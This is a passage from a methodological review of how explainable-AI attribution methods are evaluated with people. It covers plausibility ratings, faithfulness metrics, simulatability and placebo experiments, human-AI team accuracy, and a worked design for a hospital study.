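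Only 24 people produced all these ratings, an average of about 26,000 each. They had training, and a psychologist helped design the procedure, so the ratings may well be careful. But the dataset is large mostly because it covers many explanations, not many people's opinions. The raters preferred heat maps to lists of concepts on five of the six questions.

Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a program, the PASTA-score, to predict the ratings. For heat maps, it works in three steps:

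1. Lay the heat map over the image.
2. Convert the result into a list of numbers with a vision-language model such as CLIP, and add the class label.
3. Feed these numbers to a small network that has learned to output a rating.

The program predicted plausibility ratings moderately well on images and methods absent from its training. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with the annotators' most common rating. The correlation for a randomly chosen annotator was 0.84, though this probably overstates the annotators' agreement, since each one's own rating helps determine the most common one. The program predicted ease of understanding poorly, with a correlation of only 0.25 for its best version, compared with 0.72 for an annotator.

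The program does not take the classifier as an input. Two classifiers that give a photograph the same label and the same heat map will therefore get the same PASTA-score, even if one relies on the dog and the other on the snow. More training data would not make the score a measure of faithfulness.

Kazmierczak and colleagues do compare the two. For each image, they chose the explanation of a ResNet-50 with the highest predicted rating. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 over all methods. They conclude that explanations can be made more interpretable without compromising faithfulness. The evidence for this is thin, because both numbers are close to zero, they differ by about 0.005, and the comparison is with the average method rather than the best one. In the image benchmark discussed earlier, this metric also stayed near zero for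 every method under the usual settings. A fairer reading is that choosing explanations by predicted rating had no visible effect on faithfulness.

A second experiment puts more pressure on the relationship. RISE weights each random pattern of hidden parts by the classifier's output. Kazmierczak and colleagues replaced this weight with a mixture:

weight = λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × classifier's score

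At λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE, and at λ = 1 only the predicted rating counts. They give results for two images:

| λ | First image: predicted rating | First image: faithfulness | Second image: predicted rating | Second image: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.0983 | 2.82 | 0.0692 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.0874 | 2.96 | 0.0731 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.0326 | 3.15 | 0.0674 |

Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that optimising an explainer only for human preferences neglects the model's behaviour. On the first image, doing so cut the faithfulness score by two thirds, and the map marked areas with no basis in the original explanation while omitting others.

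The result for the second image is more worrying. At λ = 1 the classifier's scores no longer affect the weights, yet the faithfulness score hardly changed, from 0.0692 to 0.0674. A map should do clearly worse once it no longer depends on how the classifier responds to the image. Either the map happened to highlight the right area or, more likely, the metric was too noisy on a single image to detect the difference. Two images are too few to establish how plausibility and faithfulness trade off, but they show that a stable faithfulness score is only weak evidence that a map is still faithful.

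Comparing explanation methods can help to interpret a low rating. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used larger versions of CLIP as the classifier, predicted ratings fell for methods that rely on the network's internal activations, such as Grad-CAM, but not for methods that alter the image, such as LIME and SHAP. If the larger models had worse reasons for their classifications, ratings should have fallen for both groups of methods. Kazmierczak and colleagues suspect that artefacts in the activations caused the drop, because some large transformers store information in background patches.

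Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not carry over to new subjects, may reflect the annotators' biases, and can miss what a particular task requires.

### Higher ratings for less accurate models

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* includes a rating study from March 2026 with 65 graduate students who had at least a year's experience in computer vision. The study used the plain gradient as the attribution method throughout and compared three models: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a layer that smooths the network's internal maps. Each student saw 20 images, half from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and half from CIFAR-10, with one saliency map per model for each image.

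The students rated on a five-point scale whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. They also compared maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible. Below their answers are two measurements from the same paper, the faithfulness of the plain gradient under ROAD (high is good) and the accuracy of each model:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
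|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| ROAD, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Trust rose by a full point between the first model and the other two, while faithfulness barely changed. The two models with the more trusted maps make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images as the first. They resist attacks much better, which is a reason to prefer them in some settings, but the students could not see that from a heat map. Their comments suggest they judged the maps by appearance. They called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better.

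The paper concludes that people perceive the maps from its training method as more sufficient and trustworthy. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show whether the students understood the decisions better. Someone who doesn't know how a model reached a decision can't judge whether a map contains enough information about it. The study also doesn't compare explanation methods, because it used only one.

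### Six premises behind the use of plausibility

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, go further than most critics and recommend that nobody use plausibility to select or optimise explanation methods. Their paper examines six premises that make the practice seem reasonable. In outline, the premises and their replies are:

| Premise | Reply |
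|---|---|
| People understand plausible explanations more easily | True, but other explanations can be understandable too |
| A plausible explanation makes the model transparent | Transparency depends on faithfulness, which is a separate matter |
| Plausible explanations build trust | They raise trust in single predictions, including wrong ones |
| Explanations should resemble those that people give | An explanation is supposed to express the decision process of whoever made the decision |
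| Plausible explanations mean the model has learned good features | This is a reason to train the model differently, not to choose a different explanation method |
| A plausible explanation suggests that the conclusion is true | This holds for people arguing in good faith, but nobody has made it hold for attribution methods |

On the first premise, Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells bees from flies. If a heat map highlights an oddly shaped area, the viewer has to guess which features it marks. A map of the features a person would use solves this problem, but so does a caption naming the features in the odd map. Selecting explanations for plausibility favours the first solution and discourages work on the second.

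The fifth premise may explain why the practice feels natural. If a developer keeps the explanation method fixed and trains the model until its maps look sensible, the model changes and may have learned to use the object. If the developer instead keeps the model fixed and tries explanation methods until one gives sensible-looking maps, the model works as it did before, so any gain in plausibility comes from the presentation. Jin and colleagues accept that the first procedure can be worthwhile, but they object to the second, which is what a comparison of attribution methods does.

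For the third premise, Jin and colleagues argue that people come to trust a system over time when its behaviour is predictable, including when it is predictably wrong. An explanation should therefore lower a user's trust in a doubtful prediction. An explanation that looks good even when the prediction is doubtful raises trust at first but damages it once the user discovers the mistakes. This is a reasonable account of trust between people, but they support it with theory rather than a study of users over time.

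### What 35 neurosurgeons did

Their evidence on trust in single predictions comes from an earlier clinical study. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans and graded each tumour as high or low. They first gave their own opinion, then saw the AI's prediction with a heat map, then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

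| Final decision | Decisions | Mean plausibility | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 649 | 6.45 | 7 |
| Disagreed with the AI | 95 | 3.82 | 4 |

The difference is large and statistically significant. A further analysis, which adjusted for how easy each scan was, also linked plausible maps to more agreement. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept the AI's suggestion.

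Jin and colleagues call this evidence indirect. Because there were only two grades to choose from, a doctor who ignored the AI would often agree with it anyway, and the researchers could not distinguish such cases from real acceptance. They think that mixing the two probably makes the measured difference too small.

A second difficulty is that a doctor's agreement with the prediction may cause a high rating rather than follow from it. Doctors rate how well the map matches their own judgement, so a doctor who already thinks the tumour is high-grade may rate a map more favourably when it accompanies the prediction "high-grade". Adjusting for the difficulty of a scan does not remove this problem, because two doctors can disagree about the same scan. A cleaner experiment would show different doctors the same prediction, with a plausible or an implausible map chosen at random.

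### Misleading explanations

If plausible explanations do persuade people, they are dangerous when the prediction is wrong. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation. Such an explanation can still be faithful. A network may use the right part of the scan and still misjudge the tumour, and a heat map that accurately showed which part it used would reassure the doctor. Better faithfulness alone will therefore not eliminate misleading explanations.

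To see how often explanations are misleading, Jin and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to five networks that grade brain tumours with an average accuracy of about 89%. They measured plausibility as the share of important features inside a tumour outline people had drawn. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility was high, the network's probability for the correct grade was low, and the gap between the two was large enough. Over 370 test cases, methods with higher average plausibility also had more misleading explanations, with a high rank correlation.

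Part of this result is arithmetic. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 scans, and compare three imaginary methods:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible when the prediction is right | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Plausible when the prediction is wrong | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Plausible explanations of right predictions | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| Misleading explanations | 4 | 8 | 2 |
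| Share of plausible explanations that mislead | 10% | 10% | 3% |

Method B's explanations are more plausible than method A's and mislead twice as often. But B also gives twice as many plausible explanations of right predictions, so a doctor who sees a plausible explanation has the same 10% risk of being misled with either method. Method C is as plausible as B on right predictions and misleads least. The important difference is between how plausible a method's explanations are for right predictions and for wrong ones, which average plausibility doesn't measure. Counting misleading explanations is still useful because each one makes a real mistake more persuasive.

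Jin and colleagues caution that the 16 methods differ in faithfulness, and that the correlation might not hold among faithful methods alone. Five methods with similar and relatively high faithfulness scores showed the same tendency, but five are too few to test the correlation. One of the five, guided backpropagation, did badly in the weight-randomisation test, so whether it belongs in this group depends on which test of faithfulness one accepts.

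They also checked whether a method's plausibility stays consistent across tasks. For twelve methods, average plausibility on the brain scans correlated only moderately with average plausibility on knee scans, where the networks were right about 70% of the time. Plausibility was also lower on average for the knee scans. This fits the view that plausibility depends on the model and the task as well as the explanation method, though with only two tasks it is hard to tell whether the model or the task matters more.

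### Using plausibility as a measurement

Jin and colleagues still see a use for plausibility as a means to another goal. An evaluator can check whether plausibility falls when a prediction is wrong, if the goal is to catch wrong predictions, or when the model uses a biased feature, if the goal is to find biased models. A useful explanation method shows a strong correlation of this kind, whatever its average plausibility. They rule out using plausibility this way for transparency, understanding or trust, because it is a poor proxy for them.

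The correlations so far are modest. In one of their earlier studies, plausibility correlated with the network's probability for the correct tumour grade at about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 methods. Another found no statistical difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions on two medical tasks. The two results may be compatible, because a probability carries more information than a right-or-wrong label, but in neither case would plausibility help a doctor much in spotting a mistake. For bias, they cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanations revealed planted shortcuts only some of the time.

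For systems already in use, they recommend telling users how often misleading explanations occur, as one reports an error rate. They also suggest showing the second most likely prediction with its own explanation. If both maps look equally convincing, the user has a reason to be careful. They have not yet tested either proposal with users.

The same reasoning suggests how to improve a study like the one with the 30 texts. Users should mark their words before they see any explanation, because a heat map can draw attention to features they would not have chosen. They should mark words for the class the model predicted, or the study should separate right predictions from wrong ones. The comparison should include an explanation that ignores the model, such as an edge map for photographs or a list of typical words for texts.

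The most useful addition would be a second model known to rely on a bad reason. In the heat-map example, a reviewer could rate maps for one classifier known to use the animal and another known to use the background. Faithful maps would look plausible 90% of the time for the first classifier and 10% for the second, while unfaithful maps would look plausible 50% of the time for both. Both methods would average 50%, so the reviewer could tell them apart only by rating each classifier separately. Between the first classifier and the second, the share of plausible maps would drop by 80 points for the faithful method and by zero for the unfaithful one.

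## Testing whether people can do something with an explanation

A rating records only what someone thinks of an explanation, so there is no correct answer to check it against. Researchers can run a more demanding test by giving people a task with a known answer and counting how often they get it right. The task might be to predict the model's output for a new input, pick out the worse of two models, or decide whether to accept the model's advice.

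### Predicting the model

In a prediction experiment, participants try to predict the model's output, so an answer is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. Simulatability is how accurately people make these predictions. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, measures how often participants match the model's class and, separately, how often they identify the bird correctly. These two rates can differ widely. If a classifier is right on 90% of photographs, an expert who ignores the explanation and names every bird correctly will match the model 90% of the time. If the experimenter chooses photographs so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, the same expert will match it 50% of the time.

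It also matters when participants see the explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes an earlier protocol in which people predict a model's outputs first without explanations and then with them. Some of any improvement in the second round may come from practice. An explanation shown beside the test input can also reveal the answer. For example, if a heat map were red for "wolf" and blue for "husky", participants could predict the outputs perfectly without learning why the model produced them.

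In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues avoided both problems by giving each participant only one kind of explanation and hiding it during the test. They collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. After screening, the three analyses used 242, 240 and 241 people, or about 30 per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images.

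The three scenarios represented different uses of an explanation:

- Finding a bias: the model told huskies from wolves by the background. Half of the examples were ones it got wrong, so knowing the animals did not help.
- Learning an expert's strategy: the model told apart the leaves of two plant families whose shapes do not distinguish them.
- Understanding failures: a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of its predictions were wrong.

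The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests. An asterisk marks methods that were significantly better than no explanation:

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
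| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion (hiding one patch at a time) | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with the huskies, most methods helped somewhat with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one with a significant effect in two scenarios. But the ranking on leaves is weak evidence, because the effect of integrated gradients was significant and that of Grad-CAM was not, even though their scores differed by only 0.8 points.

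Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score. Deletion scores did not explain why the methods failed on foxes, and in the other two scenarios some of the least useful methods had the best scores. They warn that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful, but six methods and one metric are not enough to support that claim. Deletion scores depend on the reference value and can give good scores to scattered dots, so the result is good evidence against using deletion to predict whether people will benefit, but much weaker evidence about faithfulness.

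Their preferred explanation for the fox result is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which properties of those parts mattered. If a map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responded to its length, colour or outline. As evidence, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a metric that approximates human judgements of similarity. Explanations were less useful when the regions were more similar, and the foxes had high similarity under every method. They tested this idea after seeing the results, on only three pairs of classes, so it needs a new experiment.

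As a ranking of methods, these results are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern two older networks and attribution methods from 2017 or before. No one seems to have directly replicated them with new participants. The finding on huskies agrees with the earlier study by Ribeiro and colleagues, and Colin and colleagues say their finding on foxes agrees with earlier work on ImageNet.

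Later researchers have often replaced human participants with a language model, which is much cheaper. *ConSim* (2025) uses the same sequence of learning from examples and then predicting without explanations. But a language model can often classify the text by itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models gave the same answers 77% to 90% of the time under different prompts, even when one prompt contained no examples or explanations. A high score may therefore have little to do with the explanation.

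Measuring the improvement over a prompt without an explanation is more informative. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this for feature attributions put into words. Naming the most important sentence helped most, while having a language model rewrite the top evidence as fluent prose gave only very small gains. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models, so it can check whether one can stand in for the other.

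That paper also describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with a person or a language model making the prediction. This is reasonable when an explanation helps, but even then the explanation may not describe individual predictions. A program that always marked the bottom of the photograph would help people notice that the husky classifier uses snow, even though the program's output does not depend on the classifier. Repeating the experiment with a classifier that uses the animal would reveal this. An explanation that does not help may be false, or true but too hard to read.

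### Placebo explanations

Grad-CAM raised accuracy on the huskies by 21 points compared with no explanation. Some of this gain could come from having something extra to look at, if that makes people study the examples longer or try harder. Researchers can measure this effect with a placebo, which looks like a real explanation but contains no information about the model.

Colin and colleagues used a map of the visually conspicuous parts of each photograph. The overall effect of an explanation then splits into two:

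explanation − none = (explanation − placebo) + (placebo − none)

For Grad-CAM on the huskies, this is 23.9 − 3.0 = 20.9 points, so extra attention does not account for the gain. Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The placebo lowered accuracy for the huskies and foxes but raised it slightly for the leaves, and they do not report any of these differences as significant.

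Placebos matter even more for ratings. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) cite a small study of a nutrition app in which placebo explanations raised trust about as much as real ones. In their own experiment, they taught people two chess tactics, forks and pins. Participants solved up to ten practice puzzles and then up to five test puzzles without help. After a wrong move in practice, everyone saw the recommended move. One group saw nothing more, another also saw a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third also saw an informative hint such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

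The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds). Solving a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds earns 0.129, and taking 48 seconds earns 0.102. The average scores were:

| | No explanation | Placebo | Informative hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| People in the test analysis | 20 | 25 | 25 |

The placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations during practice, but significantly worse than the hint group in the test. The hint group did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which slowed people down in a task that rewarded speed.

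The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with either the practice or the assistant. According to the paper's abstract, most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality, but the experiment did not find this. The groups also gave similar ratings of how well the assistant explained its moves, so participants did not notice the difference in quality that showed up in their play. With about 30 raters per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

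The performance result is also less secure than it looks. Of the 108 people who began the practice, 97 went on to the test puzzles, but the test analysis included only 70 of them. Shymanski and colleagues removed attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. An explanation could affect all three, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. The researchers also wrote the hints themselves, so the study is evidence about placebos and ratings but not about feature attributions.

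### Finding the worse model

An accurate explanation of a model should help people notice when the model has learned the wrong thing. Experimenters can test this by deliberately introducing a fault. Colin and colleagues describe one such study, which used artificial data with a known bias. Neither of two other kinds of explanation helped people identify the features responsible.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested attributions with 796 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant compared two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings and chose the one they expected to be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The new listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right answer.

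Participants made ten comparisons. For each, they saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing, and a bar chart of each model's important features. The bars came from SHAP, from the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso), or from random numbers, which served as the placebo. Each participant saw only one of these four kinds. The models used either 19 features or 27.

The table shows how often people chose correctly. "Gap" is the difference between the two models' test scores, calculated from the paper's figures:

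| Source of the bars | 19 features | Gap | 27 features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | – | 60.2% | – |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 0.008 | 46.7% | 0.142 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 0.011 | 54.3% | 0.148 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 0.197 | 69.5% | 0.361 |

With 27 features, people who saw random numbers as a placebo were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which would have been correct for six of the ten listings. The instructions had warned against this. People who saw SHAP explanations were right 69.5% of the time, 9.3 points above the placebo group. Without a placebo group, SHAP's gain would have looked like almost 20 points over guessing.

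Dinu and colleagues conclude that attributions are of marginal use for this task and sometimes lead to worse decisions. The methods are hard to compare because the gap in quality between the two models varied. The ridge and lasso groups judged linear models, while the SHAP group judged a different kind of model, and its two models differed much more in quality. SHAP's lead with 27 features may therefore reflect an easier choice. The ridge result with 19 features is almost uninformative, because the supposedly worse model was hardly worse. The clearest negative result is SHAP with 19 features, where the gap was large and people still did little better than guessing.

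Showing more or fewer features had no detectable effect. Earlier research had found that people predict a model's output better when the model has fewer features, so an explanation might help with prediction but not with choosing between models. Differences between listings had a larger effect than almost anything else in the analysis, so the results of a study with only a few examples may mostly reflect which examples it used. Dinu and colleagues also recorded participants' confidence but report no satisfaction ratings.

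Participants in this experiment knew that one model in each pair was worse. An auditor usually has only one model and does not know whether it has a fault. A test of whether explanations help auditors must therefore include models without faults too. Otherwise, an explanation that makes every model look suspicious would appear to work perfectly.

### Deciding when to accept advice

People who use a model's advice want to make better decisions, so some experiments measure the accuracy of the person and the model together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the usual goal as complementarity, where the team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. Haufe and colleagues list four conditions to compare: the person with the AI and its explanation, the person with only the AI's output, the person alone, and the AI alone. They report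 a growing number of studies in which explanations were unrelated to team performance, and cite one in which people accepted the AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct.

Jin and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose people accept advice more readily when its explanation is plausible, but plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. They prove that a person working with the AI then cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

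For example, let the AI be right 85% of the time and the person 75% of the time. The person accepts 80% of the advice, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise relies on their own answer:

team accuracy = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.83

This average of the two accuracies must lie between them. If the person accepted everything, it would rise to 0.85, but they would contribute nothing.

Now suppose the person accepts 90% of right advice and only 40% of wrong advice. They accept right advice in 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of cases. They reject advice in 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 17.5% of cases, and get 75% of those right:

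team accuracy = 0.765 + 0.175 × 0.75 ≈ 0.90

The team now beats both members. When the AI is the more accurate one, the general condition is:

(share of wrong advice rejected) / (share of right advice rejected) > [A/(1 − A)] / [H/(1 − H)]

where A is the AI's accuracy and H the person's. Here the right-hand side is 1.9 and the left-hand side is 60%/10% = 6. If the person's accuracy were only 60%, the right-hand side would be 3.8, because a weaker person more often replaces right advice with a wrong answer. In a simulation, Jin and colleagues likewise found that complementarity was easier to achieve when the person and the AI were about equally accurate.

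The calculation also assumes that the person is equally accurate on the cases where they accept advice and those where they reject it. But people may reject advice mainly when they are sure of the answer. Suppose that on their own the person would be right on 95% of the cases where they reject advice and 70% of the others, which still averages 75%. Even if they reject right and wrong advice equally often, the team gets 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.87, which is better than either alone. If they would instead be right on 55% of the rejected cases and 80% of the others, the team gets only 0.79. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out complementarity when people can tell which cases they will get right.

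A related problem is that the same cases are often hard for both the person and the AI. If the person is right on only half of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and their overall accuracy is still 75%, the team in the more favourable example reaches 0.88 instead of 0.90. Jin and colleagues acknowledge another simplification, the assumption that users either accept advice or ignore it. A doctor might instead keep the AI's diagnosis as one possibility among several.

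A gain in team accuracy is good evidence that an explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful. The hypothetical system that highlighted irrelevant punctuation on wrong answers would do very well in this test. A simple confidence score might too. Jin and colleagues note that anything that separates right from wrong predictions could produce complementarity. If the AI can report its confidence, the comparison group should also see it. Otherwise, researchers may credit a heat map for information that a single number could provide.

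### Explanations as a basis for action

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that evaluation should also test whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them, which they call actionability. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, about the explanations that language models write for their own answers. They propose testing whether these explanations improve accuracy, calibration, time and workload compared with no explanation or a baseline one.

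Herrewijnen and colleagues describe such explanations as "questionably faithful" but potentially highly actionable, yet they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Both can be true if the explanation contains something the user can check. If the explanation for a chess program's move is that a pawn attacks both the king and the rook, a player can check this on the board, and the hint is useful even if the program chose the move for another reason. But an applicant who is told that a model refused a loan because of missed payments can check only the payments, not whether they caused the refusal. Herrewijnen and colleagues accordingly treat actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it.

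### A minimal sound study

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heat maps help its staff decide when to accept an AI's reading of a scan. The smallest useful experiment splits the staff into three groups, all of which see the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group sees nothing else, the second also sees the real heat map, and the third also sees a placebo map made without the model. The placebo should look as sharp and sensible as the real map, since people may dismiss an obviously random one.

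The main outcome, chosen before the study begins, should be the accuracy of the final decisions. Participants should record their own answer before seeing the advice. These answers measure how accurate people are alone, and whether they are more accurate on the cases where they later reject the advice. Committing to an answer may make participants less willing to change it, but this applies to all three groups. They should also say whether they accepted the advice, because agreement with the AI could not show this in the neurosurgeon study. Satisfaction and time are worth recording as secondary outcomes.

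The scans must include enough mistakes by the AI. At 85% accuracy, 40 randomly chosen scans would contain only about six. The hospital could use 28 scans that the AI reads correctly and 12 that it gets wrong, and then weight the results to match its real error rate:

team accuracy = 0.85 × (accuracy when the AI is right) + 0.15 × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

In the more favourable example above, the team is right on 97.5% of the cases where the AI is right and 45% of those where it is wrong. The weighted accuracy is 90%, while the plain average over the 40 scans is 82%. Weighting cannot correct for participants becoming more suspicious when they notice the extra mistakes, so they should not learn the correct answers during the test.

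The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate requirement is:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation of people's scores / difference)²

If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 36 people per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 142. A pilot study should check the standard deviation first. On the same assumption, a study with 30 people per group, like the one by Colin and colleagues, can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Testing several methods at once requires more people.

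Recruiting more people does not make up for having too few scans. If the hospital can find more than 40 scans, each participant should see a different random selection with the same proportion of mistakes, and the analysis should allow for differences between scans as well as between people. The rules for excluding participants should be fixed in advance and should not depend on how well or how quickly they perform, because the heat maps may affect both.
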